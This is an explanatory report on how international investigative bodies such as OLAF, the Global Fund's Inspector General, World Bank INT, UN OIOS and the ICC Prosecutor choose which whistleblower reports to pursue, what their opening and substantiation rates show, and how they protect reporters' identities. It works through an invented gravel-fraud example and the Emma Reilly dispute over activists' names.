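The bank could answer some of the criticism without naming anyone. An Independent Review Panel (2007) led by Paul Volcker, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, urged it to disclose more of INT's findings while withholding names that had to stay confidential. The panel did not discuss the VDP in its press release, but the same approach would let the bank publish how many firms had joined, how many had broken the terms and how many officials had faced action as a result.

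## How investigators decide which reports to pursue

Investigators receive reports ranging from a law firm's disclosure of its client's bribes to a two-line email sent under an invented name, and they cannot investigate them all. The Conference of International Investigators' *Uniform Principles and Guidelines for Investigations* (2009) sets out a common way of choosing. The conference, which brings together the offices that investigate fraud and misconduct for international organisations, endorsed a first version in 2003. The guidelines are not binding, though the Global Fund's investigators have adopted all 47. The guidelines cover only administrative investigations, so the ICC Prosecutor works differently.

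Under the guidelines, an office accepts complaints from any source, including anonymous ones. It acknowledges them where feasible, registers them all and checks whether they fall within its authority. It then evaluates whether each complaint is credible, material and verifiable.

### The three tests

The guidelines name these tests without defining them. A reasonable reading is:

- **Credibility:** is the account believable? It should hang together and fit what the office already knows, and the reporter should have been in a position to know it.
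- **Materiality:** would it matter enough, if true, to justify the cost of an investigation? The answer may depend on the money involved, the danger to people or the seniority of the suspect.
- **Verifiability:** could investigators realistically find evidence that would confirm or refute it?

Suppose the bookkeeper at the road-building company opens an email account under a false name and writes to INT, the World Bank's investigative unit: "The company building the northern road is cheating the World Bank. Everyone here knows. Please help."

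This message is plausible, but nothing in it suggests that the author has seen any evidence. The fraud could involve $500 or $5 million. The claim would also be almost impossible to verify, since investigators would have to search a whole contract without knowing what to look for. An office that judged the message as it stood would probably drop it.

Because the woman who filed the report left an address, an investigator can ask her which contract she means, what was false, how she knows and who else has records. She replies that the company billed for 12,000 tonnes of gravel at $25 a tonne between March and June, but only about 4,000 tonnes arrived. She has compared the invoices with the delivery slips. The quarry keeps its own log of every truck that leaves.

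The tip is now much more credible because it is specific and she has explained how she knows. It is material, since 8,000 missing tonnes at $25 each come to $200,000. Investigators can verify it by comparing the company's invoices with the quarry's log, or by digging a few holes in the road and measuring the gravel. These checks also help protect her, because they could prove the fraud without using anything she copied.

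Some honest reports will fail however many questions the investigator asks. A driver might give a detailed account of handing cash to an official in a parked car, but if nobody else saw it and the money left no trace, there may be nothing to check.

### How the five bodies choose

OLAF, the EU's anti-fraud office, calls this stage selection. According to OLAF (2026), the information it receives ranges from short anonymous emails to full legal dossiers from partner authorities. A selection team analyses this information and, if it finds "sufficient suspicion", proposes an investigation to the Director-General, who decides whether to open one.

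The regulation that governs OLAF does not define "sufficient suspicion", and the Director-General can refuse to investigate even when there is sufficient suspicion. OLAF may consider its resources and whether an investigation would be proportionate. For a case inside an EU institution, it must also consider who is best placed to investigate. A 2018 OLAF notice adds whether the office can contribute something that others cannot, and whether the case fits priorities that the Director-General sets each year. OLAF has had new investigation guidelines since 1 January 2026, so its staff may now apply these criteria differently.

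If the Director-General turns down a case despite sufficient suspicion, OLAF must promptly send the information to the national authorities or EU body concerned. Where appropriate, it must agree with the EU body on how to protect the source's confidentiality. The provision does not mention a similar agreement with national authorities. This gap is worrying because an informant's employer may have friends in the local police.

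EU institutions and member states that request an investigation are entitled to an answer from OLAF within two months, and to reasons if it refuses. If OLAF misses the deadline, the law treats the request as refused. Private informants have no such right, although the 2018 notice gave the selection unit two months to deliver its opinion on any incoming information.

OLAF's investigation units used to assess incoming reports themselves, but OLAF moved this work to a separate unit in February 2012, according to its Supervisory Committee. The Global Fund's Inspector General similarly moved screening from the Investigations Unit to the Professional Services Unit in January 2023. In the Global Fund's *Strategic Evaluation for the Office of the Inspector General* (2025), two outside assessors called the new arrangement an improvement. A separate team is probably less tempted to favour cases that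 investigators find interesting or easy, but it may also know less about what evidence investigators can get in the field.

The Global Fund's screening closely follows the conference's three tests and takes one to eight weeks, according to its *OIG Investigations Stakeholder Engagement Model*, which the OIG revised in August 2026. An investigations manager and the manager responsible for intelligence and prevention provide the safeguard at this stage. Screeners can ask the reporter for more details. They can also contact outsiders or the Fund's country team, which may help them judge a complaint but lets more people know that somebody has complained.

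The office generally investigates complaints that pass all three tests and fall within its mandate, but it does not always lead the investigation itself. At the end of 2025, oversight staff at organisations that carry out the Fund's programmes were leading 18 of its 38 active cases, according to the Global Fund. The Inspector General monitors these cases closely and uses only organisations that can show they have the capacity to investigate. However, people who report to the Fund because they distrust their employer's investigators may find those same investigators leading the case.

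INT first asks whether a complaint concerns one of the five practices the World Bank punishes, in a project the bank finances. It redirects complaints that belong elsewhere. According to the World Bank, INT then weighs the seriousness of the allegation, the possible harm to development, the complainant's credibility, the available corroboration and the money at stake. Considering credibility puts anonymous reporters at a disadvantage, because INT cannot check who they are. When a complaint falls short, INT works with the bank's operational staff to address the problem another way. An AI inspectorate would need a different measure of seriousness, because violations such as deleting a safety test have no contract value.

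OIOS, the UN's internal investigator, can investigate a report, refer it to another office or file it for information, which means keeping a record without further action. A vague complaint on file can become useful when a second person accuses the same official, though the original reporter may feel dismissed. Referral is riskier for the reporter if the matter goes to a manager who works with the suspect.

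The ICC Prosecutor's decision to investigate covers a whole situation, such as a war, rather than a single allegation. The Prosecutor's office described four phases of this decision in a 2013 policy paper. Staff first set aside communications that are clearly outside the Court's jurisdiction. They then examine whether crimes within its jurisdiction appear to have taken place. Next, they ask whether the potential cases are grave enough and whether national courts are genuinely dealing with them. Finally, they consider whether there are reasons to think an investigation would not serve the interests of justice.

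The International Criminal Court's Office of the Prosecutor examined the situation in Colombia for 17 years before deciding in 2021 not to open an investigation. The Prosecutor needs permission from the Court's judges to open an investigation unless a member state or the UN Security Council has referred the situation.

| Body | Who decides whether to investigate | What the reporter hears |
|---|---|---|
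| OLAF | Director-General, after advice from the selection team | EU officials who report learn the decision; other informants have a right only to hear that an investigation has closed |
| Global Fund | Inspector General's office, with managers checking the screening | Acknowledgement within two working days; notice when the case closes and the report is published |
| World Bank | INT | A reference number, then direct contact if the matter is within INT's remit |
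| UN OIOS | OIOS | Acknowledgement where practicable, under the conference's guidelines |
| ICC Prosecutor | Prosecutor, sometimes with judges' permission | Notice if the office decides not to proceed |

In its guidance for complainants, the World Bank does not promise to tell them how a case ended. This protects the inquiry and the accused, but a complainant who hears nothing for a year may conclude that the Bank's Integrity Vice Presidency (INT) ignored the report, and perhaps take it to a journalist.

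### From suspicion to proof

An office needs much less evidence to open an investigation than to find someone responsible. According to the Conference of International Investigators, the usual standard for a finding is that the information as a whole makes the allegation "more probable than not", meaning a chance above 50%. INT applies this standard.

A footnote in the guidelines gives a different standard for the UN, reasonable conclusions supported by adequate evidence, which comes from the UN's former Administrative Tribunal. In its 2011 *Molari* judgment, the UN Appeals Tribunal set a stricter test for cases in which a staff member could lose their job. These require "clear and convincing" evidence, which means that the facts must be highly probable. OIOS may therefore be right that an official probably stole money but still not have enough evidence for the UN to dismiss them.

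The ICC requires stronger evidence as a case proceeds. The Prosecutor needs a reasonable basis to open an investigation. To issue a warrant, judges need reasonable grounds to believe that the suspect committed a crime, and to send the case to trial, they need substantial grounds. A conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt.

The gravel case shows why an anonymous tip can start an investigation but will rarely prove anything. Suppose INT has found that one in five tips like the bookkeeper's turns out to be right. (All the probabilities here are invented.) There is then a 20% chance that her employer committed fraud, which may justify looking into the tip but is well below what a finding requires.

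INT then obtains the quarry's log, which shows the shortfall she described. If such a log is nine times as likely where there was fraud as where there was none, the odds of fraud rise to 9 to 4, a probability of about 69%. That meets INT's standard but is far below what the ICC requires to convict. If the holes in the road also show too little gravel, and this is eight times as likely where there was fraud, the odds rise to 72 to 4, or about 95%.

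This arithmetic only works if the pieces of evidence are independent. A second anonymous email making the same accusation would add little, because the bookkeeper might have written both. Under the guidelines, investigators should therefore seek corroboration wherever possible. They should also look for evidence of innocence and hear from the subject, who might say, for example, that a second quarry supplied the missing gravel.

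When the evidence is too weak to prove or disprove an allegation, INT calls it unsubstantiated. It reserves "unfounded" for allegations with no basis in fact. The distinction matters to people who file reports, since an unsubstantiated allegation may well be true.

### False reports and payment

If an investigation shows that a complaint was knowingly false, rather than an honest mistake, the office should refer the matter for further action where appropriate under the guidelines. An organisation can discipline an employee who lies, but it has less power over outsiders and almost none over someone it cannot identify. Careful screening is therefore the main protection against malicious anonymous reports.

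A report made from a bad motive can still be true. A company that lost a tender has an obvious reason to accuse the winner, but it also knows what the work should cost and may have noticed something the bank missed. Investigators can take the tip seriously without trusting the company if they can check the facts elsewhere.

The guidelines also bar investigators from paying witnesses or suspects for information, although they may cover reasonable expenses for meeting them. Payment would give people a reason to exaggerate and give the accused an easy way to attack their testimony. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, by contrast, pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money collected in successful cases with penalties above $1 million. A bookkeeper who lost her job after helping INT could expect only her expenses for the meetings, whereas the SEC's approach at least compensates people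 for the risk they take.

### AI tools in screening

The Global Fund's Inspector General now uses AI tools to summarise reports and help assess complaints, according to its 2025 annual report. The outside assessors had recommended that the office's performance measures reflect what such tools contribute. The office replied that it already used AI in triage and translation, and that it would consider further indicators. The most useful indicator would be how often the software leads staff to dismiss a complaint that deserved an investigation. This is hard to measure because nobody investigates the complaints that staff dismiss. The office could have people reassess a random sample of dismissed complaints without seeing the software's output.

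Translation and summaries could particularly help reporters who write badly or in a language that few screeners read. But a summary could leave out the one odd detail, such as the existence of a quarry log, that makes a rambling complaint verifiable. OLAF also introduced AI tools in 2025, but it describes them as aids to investigations. They find fraud-related messages in large collections of data, anonymise reports and help manage case documents.

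OLAF has noticed a steady rise in the quantity and quality of the information it receives. Some of this rise may come from informants who use chatbots to organise what they know, though that is a guess. Chatbots can also help a malicious person invent a detailed, coherent accusation. Detail is therefore becoming weaker evidence that a reporter is telling the truth, so screeners will have to rely more on records the reporter does not control.

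## How many reports arrive and how many prove right

The four offices that conduct administrative investigations received roughly 11,500 reports in their latest reporting years and opened about 900 investigations. The table gives each office's opening rate, the number of investigations opened divided by the number of reports received in the same period.

The figures come from OLAF (2026), the Global Fund's 2025 annual report and Mayer Brown's summary of the World Bank's fiscal 2025 report, the newest the World Bank lists. OIOS has two rows because it reports on peacekeeping separately. The first row comes from the United Nations report on OIOS's other work, and the second from *Activities of the Office of Internal Oversight Services on peace operations* (2026).

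| Office | Period | Reports received | Kept for closer assessment | Investigations opened | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLAF | 2025 | 4,961 | 1,142 | 254 | 5.1% |
| World Bank INT (external cases) | July 2024 to June 2025 | 4,268 | 371 | 65 | 1.5% |
| UN OIOS, outside peace operations | July 2024 to June 2025 | 1,036 | No figure | 241 | 23% |
| UN OIOS, peace operations | 2025 | 846 | No figure | 316 | 37% |
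| Global Fund Inspector General | 2025 | 416 | No figure | 25 | 6.0% |

The Global Fund reports 25 new cases in its main text but 27 in its list of performance results. Using 27 would make the rate 6.5%.

The table excludes the ICC Prosecutor because an opening rate would mean little there. Thousands of submissions may concern one war, which the Prosecutor would treat as a single investigation.

### Why the rates do not rank the offices

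Differences in what OIOS and INT count probably explain much of why OIOS looks about 15 times as willing to investigate in these figures, even excluding peacekeeping.

Investigators at the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP), which works in about 170 countries, received 1,659 communications in 2025, according to UNDP's *Annual report of the Office of Audit and Investigations* (2026). They set aside spam, scams and general grievances, which left 457 actionable cases. By the end of the year they had finished assessing 381 of these and had sent 90 on to investigation.

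UNDP's opening rate for the year depends on which counts are used. Dividing 90 by 1,659 gives 5%, about the same as OLAF's rate, while dividing 90 by 381 gives 24%, about the same as OIOS's. The rate would be 28% if all 457 actionable cases were counted as "new investigations", as UNDP describes them in the summary at the front of the report.

OLAF and INT both start from a broad count of reports. Dividing their new investigations by only the reports they kept for closer assessment raises the rates to 22% for OLAF and 18% for INT. OIOS does not say how many messages it discards before counting. If it removes spam first, its 23% should be compared with these higher rates.

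Outside peacekeeping, OIOS referred or redirected 508 reports, or 49%, to other offices and organisations. It filed another 250 for information and was still reviewing 37. Some of the 508 may have led to investigations elsewhere, but those investigations do not count towards OIOS's rate. The Global Fund, by contrast, counts cases led by its grant recipients' own oversight staff.

The offices differ in what they count as one investigation. OIOS completed 421 peacekeeping investigations in 2025, and 57 of them concerned irregular medical insurance claims at the UN mission in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Those 57 investigations implicated 57 staff members and covered 1,413 claims. An office that opened one case per scheme, instead of roughly one per suspect, would have reported far fewer investigations.

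OIOS also handles matters outside INT's remit. About 45% of the peacekeeping reports it received involved personnel matters, a category that includes unauthorised outside work and failure to meet private legal obligations. The UN has to deal with these complaints because it is the employer, whereas INT can turn away any report that does not involve one of the bank's five forbidden practices.

Finally, some investigations in the table did not come from the reports listed beside them. The Global Fund took an average of 50 days to screen a complaint in 2025, so some of that year's cases must have come from 2024 complaints. Two of its 25 cases came from the office's own review of risks rather than from a complaint. Without those two, the opening rate would be 5.5%.

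### What makes the number of reports rise or fall

The World Bank's figures cover enough years to show whether more complaints lead to more investigations. The fiscal 2020 figures come from the law firm King & Spalding, the 2022 figures from the World Bank (2022), and the rest from Mayer Brown.

| Fiscal year | Complaints | External investigations opened | Opening rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 2,958 | 46 | 1.6% |
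| 2022 | 3,380 | 48 | 1.4% |
| 2024 | 4,984 | 56 | 1.1% |
| 2025 | 4,268 | 65 | 1.5% |

Complaints rose by 68% between 2020 and 2024, but new investigations rose by only 22%. The next year, complaints fell by 14% and new investigations rose by 16%. The number of investigators probably limits how many cases INT opens more than the number of complaints does. If so, INT's opening rate would fall in any year when complaints rose, even if the complaints were as good as before.

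The Global Fund's record is similar. Complaints rose every year from 207 in 2020 to 531 in 2024, but the office opened 32 cases in 2023 and 26 in 2024. The office was deliberately reducing its backlog and concentrating on the most serious cases. It cut open cases from 83 at the start of 2023 to 38 at the end of 2025.

Complaints to the Global Fund then fell by 22% in 2025. Funding was cut severely that year, and the Inspector General paused country audits so that health programmes could focus on keeping services running. The office held only four of its ten planned awareness events. Notably fewer complaints came from four countries that usually produce many, from whistleblowers and from the Fund's own staff. The Fund thinks reduced contact with countries probably caused the fall, and it saw a similar one early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

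This explanation is convincing. Reports probably fell by a fifth because people had fewer visitors to talk to, and perhaps less hope that anyone would act. There is no reason to think that theft fell by as much while programmes were in turmoil. A low number of reports is therefore not reliable evidence that there is little wrongdoing.

A rise can be equally hard to interpret. UNDP received 56 complaints of abuse of authority in 2025, up from 30 the year before, and 50 of workplace harassment, up from 34. It flagged at least 13 of these complaints as possibly related to a reorganisation it began that year. It also thinks the wider growth in reporting may mean that staff trust the system more. Its headquarters and its Latin American offices produced relatively few complaints, which UNDP thinks may reflect under-reporting.

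OIOS opened 65 investigations into sexual exploitation and abuse in peace operations in 2025, 48% fewer than in 2024. This is one of the largest changes in the UN's figures, and its cause is also uncertain. Peacekeepers may have abused fewer people, but some missions were also shrinking or closing, and victims may have had fewer people to tell.

### How often an investigation supports the allegation

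The Global Fund closed 27 cases in 2025 and found the allegation wholly or partly supported in 14 of them (52%). UNDP closed 133 investigations and found evidence of misconduct in 57 (43%), compared with 41% in 2024. The two offices therefore substantiated roughly half of the allegations they investigated.

The same calculation is not possible with the other offices' headline figures. OLAF concluded 209 investigations and issued 216 recommendations, but one investigation can produce several recommendations. INT completed 54 external investigations and submitted 19 sanctions cases and about as many settlements, but the cases and settlements may not match the investigations one to one.

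There is some indirect evidence that INT's cases are strong by the end of the process. Mayer Brown reports that the deadline for contesting a proposed sanction passed for 15 firms and individuals in fiscal 2025, and 12 of them did not contest the sanction. Some of the 12 may have been innocent but decided that contesting would cost too much. The official who first reviews INT's cases also returned several for insufficient evidence.

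The Global Fund's 52% was well short of its 70% target. The office attributes this to cases it opened before it tightened its screening. This is plausible, because most of the cases it closed in 2025 were already open when the year began. The office took an average of 14.8 months to close a case without a published report and 33 months to produce an investigation report for publication, so the full effect of better screening in 2025 may not appear until 2027 or 2028.

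The 70% target, which the Fund has kept for 2026, could do harm. An office can raise its substantiation rate by finding more evidence or by refusing difficult cases. The bookkeeper's complaint about missing gravel would raise the rate because the quarry kept a log. A driver's report of handing an official cash in a parked car would probably lower it, even if the report were true, so a manager who wanted to reach the target would have a reason to turn the driver away.

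Eight of the 14 cases that the Fund substantiated came from investigations led by grant recipients' own oversight staff. This offers some reassurance to people who worry that their employer's investigators will suppress a complaint, but it is limited evidence without the number of such investigations that found nothing.

UNDP substantiated a larger share of sexual misconduct cases than of cases overall in 2025, even though sexual misconduct often leaves few documents for investigators to use. It closed 37 sexual misconduct cases, including those it dropped at the assessment stage, and substantiated eight (22%). On the same basis, it substantiated 57 of 462 cases of all kinds (12%). UNDP gives sexual misconduct cases immediate attention, which may explain the difference, although eight cases are too few to be sure.

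Investigators sometimes act on reports that they do not expect to prove. In 2025 UNDP sent 64 cases to managers, up from 29 in 2024, because the reported behaviour needed attention but was unlikely to meet the threshold for proven wrongdoing. These cases are not among the 57 that UNDP substantiated, but they should not be counted as false alarms.

### What a low opening rate shows

Only 1.5% of the complaints INT receives lead to an external investigation, but the other 98.5% are not necessarily false. INT set aside 91% of complaints as not actionable, and many of these may have been true accounts of problems outside its remit, such as unpaid wages or a badly placed road.

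The bookkeeper's own chance of getting an investigation is probably higher than 1.5%. Her complaint concerns a specific fraud in a bank-financed project, so INT would probably treat it as actionable, as it did 371 others. INT opened roughly one investigation for every six of those. These odds are still poor for someone risking her job, but they give her more reason to choose her evidence carefully than to stay silent.

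Reports from professional auditors are only slightly more likely to lead to an investigation. The European Court of Auditors, which audits the EU's spending, passes suspected fraud to OLAF. In 2025, OLAF began 16 selections based on the court's information and opened four investigations, a rate of 25%, compared with 22% for all selections. The court's auditors are trained, have access to accounts and have no obvious motive to lie. Since OLAF opened investigations into only a quarter of their suspicions that reached selection, its refusal to investigate a report from a member of the public is weak evidence that the report was wrong.

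The Global Fund received 416 complaints in 2025 and opened 23 cases from complaints. If each case came from a separate complaint and the Fund eventually substantiates 52% of them, it would confirm 12 complaints, or about 3% of the year's total. It would have opened no case for 393 complaints, some of which may also have been true.

We don't know how many of those 393 complaints were true. They were probably weaker on average than the ones the office chose, so the share should be lower than 52%. But even if only 10% were true, that would be about 39 complaints, more than three times as many as the office confirmed. Some might concern small sums or matters for another authority, and others might concern serious fraud that nobody could see how to prove.

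An office could estimate this share by investigating a random sample of the complaints it had dismissed. If it investigated 100 and confirmed none, it could be about 95% confident that investigation would confirm fewer than 3% of all dismissed complaints. But 100 investigations would take the Global Fund four years at its present pace. A second screener could reassess 100 complaints much faster, but would catch only mistakes visible in the complaint itself.

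Opening rates may soon fall further as investigative offices lose money and staff. UNDP expects budget cuts from 2027, just after a year of record intake, and warns that demand for investigations could start to exceed its capacity. OLAF has lost 110 permanent posts in 15 years. A fall for these reasons would not mean that the people reporting had become less honest.

### Anonymous and named reports

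All five bodies accept anonymous reports, but their headline figures do not show how many they received or how often those reports proved right. The World Bank's totals, for example, combine anonymous and named complaints.

The existing breakdowns sort reports by source, region or type of allegation rather than by whether the reporter was anonymous. OLAF separates public sources from private ones and has noticed a significant increase in private information, often with detailed claims about customs, VAT and online commerce. Some of this may come from companies whose rivals are evading duties. Private sources can give or withhold their names, so the increase doesn't show whether anonymous reporting has grown. The Global Fund distinguishes whistleblowers from its own staff, grant recipients and local assurance partners. UNDP offers an anonymous web form and a hotline run by an independent company,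 but it analyses its cases mainly by region and type of allegation.

Publishing separate substantiation rates for named and anonymous reports could mislead readers about which are more reliable. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an office receives 100 of each, and 30 in each group are true. Investigators can question the named reporters, so they prove 20 of the 30 true named reports but only nine of the 30 true anonymous ones. Named reports then appear more than twice as reliable, although reports in both groups were equally likely to be true.

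The comparison can also favor anonymous reports. Suppose the office investigates 50 of the named reports but only the 12 anonymous ones with the best independent evidence. If it proves the same 20 named and nine anonymous reports as before, its substantiation rate is 40% for named reports and 75% for anonymous ones. Anonymous reporters now look more reliable, although only the number of reports investigated has changed.

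INT applies stricter rules to anonymous allegations against bank staff, and OLAF once did the same with anonymous tips. A useful comparison of anonymous and named reports would therefore have to follow both from the day they arrived, not just from the day an investigation opened.

A fair comparison of anonymous and named reports would have to compare similar allegations. Someone who accuses a minister may be more likely to stay anonymous than someone who reports a colleague's false expense claim, and the case against the minister will usually be harder to prove. A lower success rate for anonymous reports could then reflect the power of the people they accuse.

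OLAF is well placed to produce better evidence because its mailbox lets it compare three groups: people who give their names, anonymous people who answer questions, and anonymous people who never return. If reports from the second group proved right nearly as often as those from the first, that would suggest that dialogue matters more than a name. The comparison would not be conclusive, since people with strong evidence may be more willing to come back. But it would be much better than current practice, in which offices set rules for anonymous reports without publishing evidence on how often those reports prove right.

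### Looking for misconduct without waiting for a report

The Global Fund's Inspector General wants to rely less on whistleblowers. In 2025 the office completed a pilot of its Proactive Integrity Review. Staff analysed risks across the Fund's grants, examined procurement from the start of a grant to its end and recommended stronger controls. They also found enough cause for concern to open the two investigations that did not start with a complaint.

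Nobody has to risk a job to start an investigation that begins with a regular review, and there may be no informant for a suspect to identify. Regular reviews could also protect people who do report, because a suspect might not know whether investigators examining a contract were following a tip or had chosen it themselves.

Only three of the office's 38 active cases at the end of 2025 were proactive. All three were still at the evidence-gathering stage, so it is too early to compare their substantiation rate with that of complaints. For 2026, the Global Fund plans three more proactive reviews, alongside about 18 major cases that begin with an allegation.

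UNDP is taking a similar approach but with more software. In 2025 it set up a unit for artificial intelligence, data science and financial forensics, and it plans to introduce the unit's tools in phases from 2026. It hopes to detect signs of fraud, statistical outliers and "potential proxies for sexual misconduct", but does not explain what those proxies would be. Using them would require great care, because sexual misconduct is rare enough in any staff database that even a fairly accurate tool could flag many innocent people for each guilty one.

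This kind of software also works only if the fraud looks unusual. If the road builder billed for a normal amount of gravel at a normal price, a scan of its invoices would find nothing wrong. The bookkeeper spotted the fraud in the delivery slips, which her employer had no reason to send to the bank.

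## How a reporter's identity is protected and how it gets out

Suppose the bookkeeper's employer is building its road with EU money, and she gives OLAF her name instead of using the anonymous mailbox. The staff who register reports will see her name first, followed by the investigators. The case may then go to managers at the EU body funding the road, to her employer and to a national prosecutor. Rules limit what each may learn, but these limits get weaker as the case moves away from OLAF.

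### Inside the investigating office

OLAF's staff need authorisation to disclose what they learn at work, even after they leave. The European Union's regulation on OLAF places the same duty on the members and staff of OLAF's Supervisory Committee. In investigations inside EU institutions, "professional secrecy" covers everything OLAF collects. For investigations of outside firms, such as the road builder, the regulation refers only to "the relevant provisions", so the bookkeeper might need a lawyer to find out which rules protect her.

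Investigators often have to tell managers something about a case. When OLAF finds that an EU official may be a suspect, it must tell the institution that employs the official. It must use a different channel if the usual one might leak, and in exceptional cases the Director-General can delay the notice. If EU money needs protecting in the meantime, OLAF also gives the institution a summary of the facts and can recommend special confidentiality measures. None of these provisions requires OLAF to name its source, but the facts can still point to that person, since a manager who reads that the delivery slips do not match the invoices will wonder who had seen both.

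A broader rule, Staff Regulation 1.2(i), forbids UN staff to give any government or person non-public information that they know through their job. The UN Dispute Tribunal quotes it in *Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2023), a judgment about a human rights officer who lost her job. Staff can disclose such information if the Secretary-General authorises it, or "as appropriate in the normal course of their duties". The second exception is broad enough that an official who thinks answering governments' questions is part of the job could use it to justify a disclosure.

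### What the accused can find out

The EDPS (2016), the EU's data protection supervisor, advised that the most effective way to encourage staff to report is to assure them that their identity will be protected. But an accused firm may have an honest reason to want the name. The source could be a competitor or someone the firm sacked for stealing, and the firm can't point this out without knowing who the source is. The firm may also want the name so it can punish the source, and investigators usually can't tell which reason it has.

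Under OLAF's rules, the accused are told the facts of the case but not who reported them. An EU official must be told they are under suspicion as soon as the investigation points to them, unless this would harm the case. Before OLAF reaches conclusions about a named person, it must send them a summary of the facts and normally allow at least ten working days for comments. It can postpone this step to keep an investigation secret.

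If OLAF recommends a prosecution, the accused can also ask for the parts of its final report that concern them. OLAF needs the consent of the authorities that received the report, but must grant access if none objects within 12 months. This right does not override the confidentiality of whistleblowers and informants.

In September 2006, OLAF inspected an Italian company's books over EU-funded projects in the Friuli Venezia Giulia region. Within weeks, the company's representative asked for the documents that had prompted the inspection, arguing that anyone who accused the company should be ready to take responsibility for the accusation. OLAF refused, and in 2012 the European Ombudsman, whose staff had inspected the file, agreed. The Ombudsman also accepted that a redacted copy would be useless, because OLAF would have to remove everything that might identify the informant.

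The Ombudsman had asked the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) for advice on the case. The EDPS said that an informant's identity should stay confidential unless this would break national rules on court procedure or the informant has maliciously lied. It added that the protection should generally continue after an investigation closes, since the informant is no less vulnerable then.

The Ombudsman did agree with the company on one point, and criticised OLAF for taking too long to tell it the outcome. OLAF had apparently decided in November 2006 to take no further action against the company, but did not tell it until 2009. The delay was also bad for the informant, because an employer that knows it has been accused and hears nothing more for two years has reason to keep looking for the person who accused it.

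A firm accused by the World Bank receives INT's Statement of Accusations and Evidence with the notice that starts its case, according to Bass, Berry & Sims. INT has tried to withhold some evidence. In one case it argued that the material was confidential personnel information, which it could disclose only with the individual's consent. According to an article on LexBlog, the Sanctions Board refused, pointing out that INT could redact whatever was confidential, and at least three attempts of this kind have failed.

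The bank's written rules now allow for such requests, as in the 2023 provision for participants in the Voluntary Disclosure Program. In December 2025 the bank issued new procedures for projects involving MIGA, its political-risk insurer. These procedures also include rules on withholding evidence from accused parties, according to the World Bank Group Sanctions Board's *Sanctions Board Insights* (2026).

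Withholding evidence can hurt an innocent firm. An undated article on JD Supra, a site for legal commentary, describes a Colombian contractor that could not bid for World Bank projects for 18 months before the bank's sanctions board cleared it. The contractor alleged that INT had withheld evidence in its favour and colluded with a competitor. These are one party's accusations, but a firm would find it very hard to prove them if INT could keep its sources and their statements secret.

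### Three partial solutions

Investigators can remove names from the evidence, summarise it, or prove the case from something else. Suppose that nine people at the road-building company handle invoices, six see delivery slips, and only the bookkeeper and one colleague see both. (The numbers are invented.)

Redaction would do little to protect her, because even if INT deleted her name from a statement that compares the invoices with the slips, her employer would still have only two suspects.

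A summary would hide her better. Any of the 13 people who see either kind of document could have reported that "the company billed for more gravel than it received." But the company cannot answer that accusation without knowing the months and quantities, and once INT adds them, the number of possible sources starts to fall again.

Independent corroboration, such as the quarry's log, is the best of the three. INT can show the company the whole log, which gives the company a fair chance to dispute it. The log also helps protect the reporter's identity, because the source could just as easily be someone at the quarry.

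An employer will guess that investigators had inside help if their first request is for the northern road's delivery slips from March to June. Investigators could instead ask for two years of records on several contracts, which would take longer to read but reveal less. Some alleged misconduct leaves no records, and INT can then lose the case if it protects an unwilling witness.

### "Absolute anonymity" and the national prosecutor

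OLAF promised informants "absolute anonymity" when it opened the mailbox in 2010. Its Supervisory Committee now warns in *I suspect that EU money has been used fraudulently*, a page of advice for the public, that OLAF "cannot guarantee anonymity" after a case goes to national or disciplinary authorities.

Both statements can be true, because the promise was about what OLAF learns when a message arrives and the warning is about what happens after OLAF passes the case to another authority. If the sender leaves no name, OLAF has none to pass on. The warning applies to everyone who contacts the office, including people who sign their emails. OLAF can only ask the other authority to be careful with their names.

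OLAF sends its final report to the national authorities together with any relevant related documents. When it tells the European Public Prosecutor's Office about a suspected crime, it must include any available information about victims, suspects or "other persons involved", a phrase broad enough to cover an informant. National rules then determine what a defendant may see. Under OLAF's 2018 privacy notice, the office may also send a file to authorities outside the EU or to another international organisation, even if it has dismissed the case.

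The warning also matters for people who use the mailbox, because national police can seize an office computer or question everyone who handled a set of invoices. The 2010 promise was too strong because OLAF could vouch for its own system but not for what a prosecutor might do with the message.

Publication seems to be a smaller risk. According to the European Ombudsman, OLAF gave a journalist most of two final reports and three sets of recommendations in July 2025 but withheld personal data. OLAF can keep this data secret even after all follow-up has ended.

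### The Chinese activists' names

A long dispute between the UN's human rights office in Geneva (OHCHR) and one of its own staff shows how an organisation can give names away without a leak or a court order. The people concerned were activists rather than tipsters. They had registered to attend the Human Rights Council, the UN's main human rights forum, and many intended to speak there in public. China wanted to know who was coming, and OHCHR had that information in advance because it runs the Council's secretariat.

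Emma Reilly, a British lawyer at the UN human rights office, learned of the practice in 2013 while helping with the Council's meetings, according to the South China Morning Post's *What to do when the UN human rights office may have violated*. The UN Appeals Tribunal's *Emma Reilly v. Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2025) records her account that China's diplomats sent a list of 12 or 13 names and the secretariat told them which of these people were coming. She said the diplomats then claimed that those people were a security risk, but UN security staff disagreed, and the secretariat told China so.

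In a March 2021 statement defending the UN, its spokesman Stéphane Dujarric said that confirming names had never put an activist at risk, according to Scoop's *Whistleblower Rejects UN Denial That It Handed Names Of Dissidents To China*. UN Watch, a campaign group that often criticises the UN, reports the rest of the statement in *Whistleblower rejects UN denial it handed names of dissidents to China*. Dujarric said the office stopped giving out lists in 2006 and afterwards confirmed only the names of well-known people when governments asked about them, a practice it ended in 2015.

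The two sides therefore agree that the office confirmed names, but on little else.

| Question | Reilly's account | The UN's public account | What the 2023 judgment adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whose names did the office confirm? | Those of activists on China's list, without their knowledge | Those of well-known people, whose names were already public | The evidence included a government's email asking about named people before a 2013 session |
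| Did only China get this help? | Yes; the office refused Turkey in 2012 | It answered "Member States" | No finding |
| Did it stop in 2015? | No | Yes | No finding, but Reilly testified that the UN had said at earlier hearings that it had not stopped |
| Did it endanger anyone? | Yes, activists and their families | No | An activist described serious risks, and the UN did not seriously challenge the evidence |

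The activist testified before the UN Dispute Tribunal, which hears staff members' cases against the UN. Judge Margaret Tibulya heard the testimony in a closed session and called the witness only W01. He described how the authorities had put pressure on a relative because of his work. He also said that he announced his appearances at the Council only afterwards, so that nobody could use his family to stop him. This was a good answer to the UN's argument that the names were already public, because even a well-known activist's travel plans can be secret.

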